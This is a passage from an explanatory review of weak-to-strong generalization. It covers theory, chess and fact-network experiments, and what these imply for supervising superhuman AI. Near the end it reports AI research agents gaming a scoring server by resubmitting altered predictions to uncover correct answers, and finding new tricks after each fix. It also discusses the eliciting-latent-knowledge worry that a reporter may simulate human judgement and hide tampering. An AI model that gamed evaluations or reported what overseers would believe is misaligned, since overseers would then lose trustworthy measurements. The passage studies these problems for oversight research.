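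The paper suggests that the third model failed because its data were less diverse. Players rated up to 1500 agreed with one another more often in common positions than players in the weaker groups did, so there were fewer independent mistakes to cancel out. The researchers could measure this agreement only in positions that occur many times, mainly openings and endgames. Both successful models also ended up at about 1500, which may be the limit for a network of this size that can't see the board.

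The chess result is good evidence that a model can outperform its sources without having seen better play. It is weaker evidence about weak-to-strong training, because the chess models learned from a huge number of players and from far more examples than a few thousand labels. According to the paper, the effect removes errors and gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

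A smaller test in the same paper is closer to ordinary classification. Five labellers assigned lists of 100 numbers to ten classes, each using a distorted copy of the correct rule. A linear model trained on 10,000 examples, each labelled by one of the five at random, beat the best labeller when the labellers' distortions were large and the temperature was low.

### Averaging, selecting and composing

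Averaging fails when the sources share a misconception, but a model can still beat all of them if the better-informed ones supply more of the relevant data. Abreu and colleagues call the averaging route skill denoising and the second route skill selection. They distinguish both from skill generalization, in which the model combines facts that no one source has all of.

To test them, the researchers built a network of facts about fictional people, places and things, keeping the structure of real data but inventing the names. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about these facts, sometimes getting them wrong, and the researchers fine-tuned language models on the paragraphs.

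In the averaging experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, a fine-tuned GPT-2 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0. This works because about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right answer to any given question, while the other 80 give many different names. At a temperature of 1, the model was hardly better than a single expert.

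Selection doesn't need a vote. For two experts $a$ and $b$, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r$ is an expert's accuracy on question $x$ and $g$ is the share of the training text on $x$ that the expert wrote. Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of medical questions and 50% of legal ones, and a lawyer is the reverse. Each averages 70%. If each writes half of the text on both subjects, a model that samples its answers also gets 70%. If each writes four fifths of the text on their own subject, the model gets 82%. In the experiment, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could together train a nearly perfect model, as long as there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

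Composition was much harder. One expert might know who founded a company and another where the founder was born, and the model has to give the birthplace of the company's founder. Llama 3.2 1B learned nearly all the single facts and also trained on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. On two-step questions that no expert could answer, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for guessing from how often names and relations occur together. More varied phrasing of the single facts raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Writing out that step makes the task selection again, because the model only has to recall one expert's fact and then another's.

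The facts were fictional, so the gains didn't depend on stored answers. They may still have depended on pretraining, since GPT-2 and Llama had both been pretrained as usual.

### A bound from disagreement

Theorists have also worked out how much a student can gain from a single supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), prove that a student's error is at most its supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two:

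$$d(\text{student},\text{truth}) \le d(\text{supervisor},\text{truth}) - d(\text{student},\text{supervisor})$$

Here $d$ is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student disagrees with it by 2, the student's error is at most 3. The proof takes four steps:

1. Consider every function that the student could compute after fine-tuning. Assume that this set is convex, which means that blending any two of the functions gives another one in the set. This is true if fine-tuning changes only the model's last linear layer.
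2. Assume that the correct function is in the set.
3. Assume that training finds the function in the set with the smallest average squared difference from the supervisor's labels. Geometrically, this is the point of the set nearest to the supervisor.
4. From that nearest point, the directions to the supervisor and to the correct function form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the bound.

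The student gains because some of the supervisor's mistakes don't fit any function the student can compute. For example, a student that can only fit straight lines can't reproduce small wiggles in its supervisor's predictions. If the student's set of functions includes all their linear combinations, the bound is exact and matches Li and Cai's formula for a student that would make no errors if trained on correct labels.

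An evaluator can measure the disagreement without correct labels, but can use the bound to predict a gain only if the second assumption holds. A student that can only give the same answer to every question, for example, will disagree with its supervisor a great deal and learn nothing. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only come close to the truth. If the best available function has an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound loosens by a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so an error of 0.01 can loosen it by about 0.1 before constants. A limited number of labels adds another term, which halves only when the number of labels grows sixteenfold.

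The theorem doesn't depend on where the student's features came from. In language models they come from pretraining, and the paper suggests that the supervisors that disagree most with a strong model are best at eliciting its existing knowledge.

### Wide networks with random features

Random-feature networks are a clearer case of a student with no pretraining. They have two layers. The first layer's weights are random and never change, so each unit computes an arbitrary feature of the input, and training adjusts only how the second layer combines these features. A stronger model is one with more units. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a much wider student can beat a narrow supervisor, even when the supervisor is as good as its width allows.

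The gains can be large. With ReLU units, which are common and output zero for negative inputs, the student's error can fall to roughly the supervisor's error raised to the power 1.49. In a linear version, the power is 2. If the supervisor's squared error is 0.01, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, the student's would be about 0.001 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, ignoring constants. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error can't fall below three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error. This limit applies to students that start from zero, and they note an exception for a student that starts from a pretrained model.

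In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that ReLU students can also reach the square of the teacher's error when the correct function has a single level of complexity. The result assumes, without proof, that certain random quantities behave as if Gaussian, although the paper's simulations match the result closely.

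Simple algebra shows where the square comes from. Let $f^*$ be the correct function, scaled to have size 1, and let $L$ be the supervisor's squared error. Since the supervisor is the best fit its width allows, its labels are

$$f_{\text{supervisor}} = (1-L)\,f^* + e$$

where $e$ is a mistake unrelated to $f^*$, with a squared size of $L - L^2$. A student that copied the first part and left out $e$ would be wrong only because the first part is slightly too small. Its squared error would be $L^2$.

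Stopping training early lets the student avoid copying most of the supervisor's mistake $e$. A wide network learns simple patterns quickly and complicated ones slowly, and most of a narrow supervisor's mistake lies in complicated patterns near the limit of what the supervisor can represent. After training for time $t$, the student has copied a share $1-\exp(-\psi t)$ of each pattern, where $\psi$ is how fast it learns that pattern. The table gives an invented example with a supervisor error of 0.04, $\psi = 1$ for the correct pattern and $\psi = 0.01$ for the mistake.

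| Training time | Share of the correct pattern copied | Share of the mistake copied | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.15 |
| 8 | almost 100% | 8% | 0.0019 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 100% | almost 100% | 0.040 |

At time 8, the student's error is close to 0.04², or 0.0016. If training continues long enough, the student copies everything and is no better than its supervisor.

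This kind of gain has limits that matter for weak supervisors. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, a very wide student could reach an error of 0 with correct labels, so PGR on squared error is at most $(L-L^2)/L$, or $1-L$, where $L$ is the supervisor's error. This limit is 0.96 for a supervisor with an error of 0.04, but only 0.4 for one with an error of 0.6. The student also can't recover any part of the correct function too complicated for the supervisor to represent. If the correct function mixes simple and complicated parts, the best stopping time for one may be wrong for the other. In one of their examples, the best power of $L$ in the student's error is 5/3 instead of 2.

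Wu and Sahai (2025) prove in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that a student classifier can generalize well even when its supervisor's labels are close to random guesses. The student's features suit the task better than the supervisor's, an advantage that pretraining could provide. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves gains for convolutional networks when a nonlinear student learns its own features from a linear supervisor's labels. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that training a student on a supervisor's labels can change how fast test error falls as models and datasets grow.

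### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

A student can beat its supervisor even when it is no larger and trains without early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) starts with two linear models that have the same features and training rule. The supervisor trains on labels that are correct except for noise, and the student trains to completion on the supervisor's predictions for $m$ new examples.

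Each model has $p$ weights to learn and chooses the smallest weights that fit its labels exactly. With at least $p$ labels, the student recovers the supervisor's weights exactly and gains nothing. With fewer, it keeps only the part of those weights that its examples reveal:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{student}} = P\,\hat\beta_{\text{supervisor}}$$

Here $P$ is a projection onto the $m$ dimensions that the examples span. It tends to keep directions in which the inputs vary a lot and drop those in which they vary little. The student gains if the dropped directions held a larger share of the supervisor's noise than of its useful knowledge. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, the projection would reduce the noise and the useful knowledge equally, and the student would gain nothing.

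The number of labels is therefore the limiting factor. In one simulation with 400 weights, the student did worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more, until the advantage shrank to nothing near 400 labels. In another, with noisier labels for the supervisor and inputs that varied in fewer directions, the student did better than its supervisor with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more.

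When the two models have different random features, the student does need more features than its supervisor. The scarcer of labels and features must also fall in an intermediate range, while more of the other does no harm. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in language models. Dan Busbridge and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding more labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the two models differed greatly in size. This result is consistent with the theory, but also with a student that has stored answers and gradually learns to ignore them.

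Some of these gains come from correcting a badly trained supervisor. In the shared-feature case, the supervisor fits every noisy label exactly, so it learns a lot of noise. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights to keep a model from fitting noise. A student with a suitable penalty can beat a supervisor whose penalty was too small, but it can't beat the supervisor this way if the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best value. An evaluator could check for this in a weak-to-strong experiment by tuning the supervisor's training more carefully and seeing whether the student's lead shrinks.

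### What carries over to language models

None of these students had stored answers, but each had a helpful bias. Charikar and colleagues' student can compute the correct function. The random-feature student learns the correct pattern sooner than the supervisor's mistakes, so someone has to stop its training at the right time. In the bottleneck model, the useful information has to lie where the inputs vary most. Researchers can build these properties into a simple mathematical problem. In a language model that judges science questions or chatbot replies, they may well come from pretraining.

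Moniri and Hassani model this possibility. They show that a student whose penalty suits the task can outperform a supervisor with the best possible standard penalty, and they argue that such a penalty could come from the student's architecture or from better pretraining. In another of their models, the correct answer has an easy part specific to the task and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor learns only the easy part. A pretrained student learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels, keeps its own knowledge of the hard part, and outperforms the supervisor. The student needs both the labels and pretraining, and it never had the answers to the task itself.

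There is little direct evidence from language models trained from random weights. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens to predict both the real next token and a weaker model's predictions. With a 0.7-billion-parameter supervisor that had trained on only 30 billion tokens, the student's average score across 15 benchmarks was about half a percentage point higher than that of the same model trained on text alone, a relative gain of 1.3%. The researchers picked the best of six weightings for each kind of test, which favours small positive results, and the same supervisor made the student slightly worse at predicting text. The student got 80% of its training signal from real text, and using only the supervisor's predictions generally worked less well than mixing the two. The experiment shows that a weak model's predictions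 can be useful to a stronger one in pretraining, but not that a language model can surpass its supervisor on weak labels alone.

Even if Yao and colleagues are right that pretraining is essential for language models, it may only supply features that make the correct rule easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. So a student outperforming its supervisor does not prove that it had already learned the task in pretraining.

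In all of these theories, the student gains by failing to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes. Checking if the gain shrinks when those mistakes follow a pattern should therefore be informative for language models too, whether the useful features came from pretraining or from the architecture. The theories can't be used to estimate how many points of a language model's improvement came from averaging, because powers such as 1.49 and 2 describe squared error in very large idealized networks.

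Averaging can't explain every gain, either. It works when many labels bear on the same rule or fact. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, 100 experts wrote about every fact, so the right answer could win the vote. A set of science questions rarely has such repetition. Labels on questions about magnets and planets contain no information about which organisms people use to make yogurt. A student that corrects many unrelated factual mistakes must therefore have learned most of those facts in pretraining. Averaging is a much more plausible explanation for tasks in which one rule covers many examples, such as sentiment or grammar.

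## What each explanation implies for supervising superhuman systems

Suppose a company asks human reviewers, the weak supervisor, to judge whether long programs written by an AI system are safe to run, then trains a more capable model on their judgements. Without correct labels, the company can't measure how much the model improves on the reviewers. It has to rely on earlier experiments, and what it should expect depends on where the gains in those experiments came from.

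### When people are the weak supervisor

If earlier students gained mainly by recalling answers, the gain should disappear where no human has written the answer down. A student that read thousands of reports on known security flaws may catch one that the reviewers missed, but it would have no advantage with a new kind of flaw. The reviewers could check this by planting new kinds of flaws in programs and seeing whether the student finds them.

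If the gain came from latent knowledge, it depends on how readily the model represents the target and on whether the labels are good enough to identify it. Wen and colleagues' work on label-free elicitation includes a rare example with real people as the weak supervisor, in which annotators picked which of two blog posts a man wrote. They were right on 53.8% of the 48 training examples, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The model reached 80% accuracy when prompted with correct labels, but the annotators' labels were too poor to elicit that ability.

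Averaging would remove the reviewers' independent mistakes but not the ones they share. If they are wrong about 30% of programs, and on a third of those they all miss the same well-disguised flaw, averaging can't raise the student's accuracy above 90%. Shared mistakes are probably more common on tasks beyond human ability, because people who can't follow a program will tend to judge it by the same cues, such as tidy comments.

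Adding AI reviewers may not improve supervision much. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. When models graded answers, they also favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A panel of AI reviewers could therefore become less independent as its members improve.

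If the weak supervisor added knowledge of its own, people supervising a superhuman model the same way would need information the model lacks. Such information will become rare for scientific facts, but people will still know what they want. Only the user knows what a program was meant to do, just as no model could predict that Wen and colleagues preferred poems about the sun.

Some of this knowledge may be hard to put into words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports testing whether written messages could convey 1,270 concepts to language models. Messages worked for 321 concepts, and the paper projects that they could work for 884 more with larger models, which leaves 65. The paper suggests that concepts naming social norms may be hard to convey in words because they depend on shared social experience. People might convey such concepts through labelled examples instead,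 though the failure of written messages doesn't show that this would work.

### The case that elicitation is enough

Burns and colleagues argue that supervisors don't need to teach a strong model anything new. If a model can write complicated code, it should also represent whether that code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which of the model's concepts to report. The same approach could be used to get the model's judgements about whether a statement is true, whether code contains a security flaw, or whether an action endangers anyone. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this view as the usual assumption behind such methods.

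The best support for the argument comes from systems that formed human concepts without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it must have formed these concepts, or something close to them, because they help to win games. If "this program deletes files that the user wants to keep" is a similarly useful concept, a capable programming model will represent it, and a modest number of flawed labels might be enough to pick it out.

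This depends on the model having the right concept. Burns and colleagues list as an assumption of their plan that a future model will represent something like honesty, in a form that people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. They don't think such assumptions are valid by default.

The main objection is that a model can be good at a task without having an easily elicited concept of success by human standards. Today's student models were trained on many human discussions of good and bad code. A future model might instead learn to find security flaws through reinforcement learning, by trying millions of attacks, without any text connecting what it learned to the word "unsafe". By 2026, models had already solved mathematics problems that no person had solved, so models can already have knowledge that is missing from human text.

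*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that human concepts can fade as a network processes a position. In a grandmaster-level chess model with 270 million parameters, the early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in deeper layers. This is only a partial problem for elicitation, because an evaluator can probe the early layers, but the layers closest to a model's decision may be the hardest to interpret in human terms.

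Elicitation can also produce an answer when the model has none. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but no method they tested did this reliably. People supervising a superhuman system would have trouble telling whether a confident answer was unfounded or reflected knowledge they lack.

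### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero has human concepts, so a model can share our knowledge without having read it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to answer the harder question of whether anyone can extract knowledge that people don't have.

They first looked for signs that such knowledge exists. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The count only roughly estimates the number of concepts, and the 5% difference doesn't show that the extra directions are useful.

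Finding individual concepts took four steps:

1. Choose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. Use AlphaZero's search to get the line of play it preferred and some worse alternatives, then find a direction in the activations that scores the preferred line higher throughout. This direction is the candidate concept.
3. Teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in such positions. Keep the concept only if training on examples of it helps more than training on random positions.
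4. Keep the concept only if AlphaZero's games account for its direction better than human games do.

The teaching stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

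| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work.

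Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a proof of concept.

The result is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that a superhuman system can hold knowledge that experts lack but can learn. However, the researchers found this knowledge using AlphaZero's own search, which ranks lines of play, rather than human labels. They also kept only the concepts that were easiest to teach. The 98% they discarded may include noise and familiar ideas, but also knowledge that nobody could learn from a few examples.

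AlphaZero would make a good student in a weak-to-strong experiment. Club players could label which side is better in a set of positions, and researchers could fine-tune the network on those labels and check its judgments against a deep search. The experiment would have human supervisors and a superhuman student whose original training included no human games.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

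Besides pretraining leakage, Burns and colleagues warn of a problem they call imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a model trained on human labels could learn to predict the label a person would give, including the mistakes, and never report its own conclusions. The students in the 2023 experiment had been trained on vast amounts of human writing but had no comparable exposure to small models' errors, so copying their supervisor may have been unusually difficult.

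*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the theoretical version of this worry, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict that picture correctly, so the owners train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

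The owners can train the reporter only on cases that people understand, and at least two reporters would do well on those. A direct translator reports where the predictor represents the diamond as being. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two agree whenever people are right, so the training data can't separate them. If the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe and the direct translator disagrees.

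Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator's answers will differ from 20 labels, while the human simulator's will match them all. Training therefore favours the human simulator. Correcting the labels would remove this advantage, but both would then fit the labels equally well.

Several proposals try to rule out the human simulator by penalizing something that only it does. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards answers for varying with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator would ignore most of that state. The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. The reporter randomly picks one of the situations a person would consider possible and answers as if it were true, so its answers vary with the state but are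 no more honest.

These worst-case arguments don't show how often training would produce a human simulator, but Burns and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much students copy their supervisors. On their chatbot preference data, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data, because it was learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping when accuracy peaked, which requires correct labels to detect, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, also warns against training the strong model for too long.

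The student's agreement with its supervisor also showed that it was copying mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student agrees with it on exactly 60%. A student that agrees on 75% must be copying the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of the questions. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

Larger students copied fewer of the weak supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them and the researchers hadn't stopped training early. That would be reassuring if it continued with human supervisors, but it might not, because a larger model trained on human text is likely to be better at predicting human errors. Its pretraining gives it less direct exposure to a small model's errors.

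To test what happens when copying is easy, Burns and colleagues added to every question a sentence that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked for the student's. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since the student could read the supervisor's answer in the prompt. But a model that predicts human judgements accurately would be in a similar position without the added sentence.

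Another of their experiments shows which human mistakes a student might correct. They trained linear classifiers on a model's activations for the SciQ questions. When the supervisor could use only some of the student's features, the student could reproduce its labels perfectly and improved very little on the supervisor. When the supervisor's errors were random instead, the student improved a lot. When the researchers added random errors to the limited supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, removing the noise but keeping the systematic mistakes. With human supervisors, the equivalent would be a student that only matches a careful, well-rested reviewer.

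People could avoid some mistakes by labelling only the cases they understand and hoping the student generalizes to harder ones. When Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models often performed well after training only on easy examples. The strategy's success may therefore depend on whether the hard cases need the same skill as the easy ones.

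*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests describing the supervisor's flaws to the student instead. Each training prompt includes a description of who is judging the answer, and after training the prompt describes an ideal judge. In one test, they rewarded a model for agreeing with users about simple addition even when the users were wrong, and stated in each prompt how easily the judge was swayed. When the prompt described a strict judge, accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without descriptions, though three of the nine runs failed.

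A second test trained a model on one-sided political articles. Describing each article's slant raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method prevented only part of the drop. The method also requires people to know how their judgements are flawed, and they can't describe a flaw that none of them has noticed.

### A PGR of 0.97

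In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, AI agents raised PGR on chat preferences from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97, which seems to show that the remaining gap is easy to close. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on tasks the agents hadn't worked on. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human researchers' result on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The best method's results are good evidence that the agents had found more than a quirk of the chat data. The second-best method's failure on code is a warning for anyone supervising a superhuman system, because without correct labels nobody would have known that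 it made the student worse.

The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and some exploited this. With yes-or-no questions, an agent can change one prediction, resubmit the set and see whether PGR rises, which reveals the correct answer. On a test of 1,000 questions, 1,001 submissions would reveal every answer. Wen and colleagues report that agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about. One agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. On code, another agent worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right.

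Limiting submissions didn't help much. The cheating stopped only at very strict limits, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix.

The method that brought no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 was probably not the agents' best. Anthropic's shorter account calls it the most effective, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. It treats the supervisor's label $w$ as a noisy reading of the correct label $y$ and combines it with the student's own view:

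$$P(y \mid w, x) \propto P(w \mid y, x)\,P_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)$$

The first factor estimates how reliable the supervisor is on example $x$. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the result depends mostly on the student's own prediction, so the method can help only if that prediction is good. On the production data, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the gain was only half a point.

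The latent-knowledge explanation predicts this for a target that the model doesn't readily express. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking for the preferences as a choice between "A" and "B" was too simple. The earlier success of label-free training with Claude 4 Sonnet supports this suspicion, since it suggests that the model had much of the relevant knowledge.

### How the choice of method lets the answers in

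Correct labels can influence a weak-to-strong result even when researchers search for methods honestly. The student is never trained on those labels, but researchers use them to score each method and keep the best, which can inflate PGR.

Luck is one reason the best-scoring method's PGR can be too high. Suppose 100 methods each have a true PGR of 0.2, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, and the test has 1,000 questions. Chance moves each student's accuracy by about 1.5 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score nearly 4 points too high on average, so its measured PGR will be about 0.58. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because every method is tested on the same questions and the errors overlap. Testing the winner on new questions removes the inflation.

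New questions don't remove the other effect, which comes from choosing a method that actually works on the task. In this invented example, one method relies on the supervisor and another on the student.

| Method | PGR on film reviews | PGR on a task the student misunderstands |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the supervisor | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Trust the student | 0.8 | -0.3 |
| Choose by score on correct labels | 0.8 | 0.5 |

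Researchers who choose the method for each task by its score would report an average PGR of 0.65, and they would find about the same on new questions from both tasks. But neither method averages more than 0.35 on its own. The rest comes from knowing which method to use for each task, which people supervising a superhuman system wouldn't know. Stopping training at the best moment is the same kind of choice, and it raised PGR by 15 points in Burns and colleagues' language tasks.

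Anthropic's tests on mathematics and code reduce this problem because the agents had developed their methods on chat. Some of the problem remains because the researchers could still adjust each method's settings for the new tasks.

A stricter test would fix the method, its settings and the stopping point before anyone looks at the correct labels for the final task, and then score the student once. The write-up should also state the number of earlier scored attempts. The tasks used to choose the method should be easier than the final one, because people choosing a method for a superhuman system could grade only the easier work.
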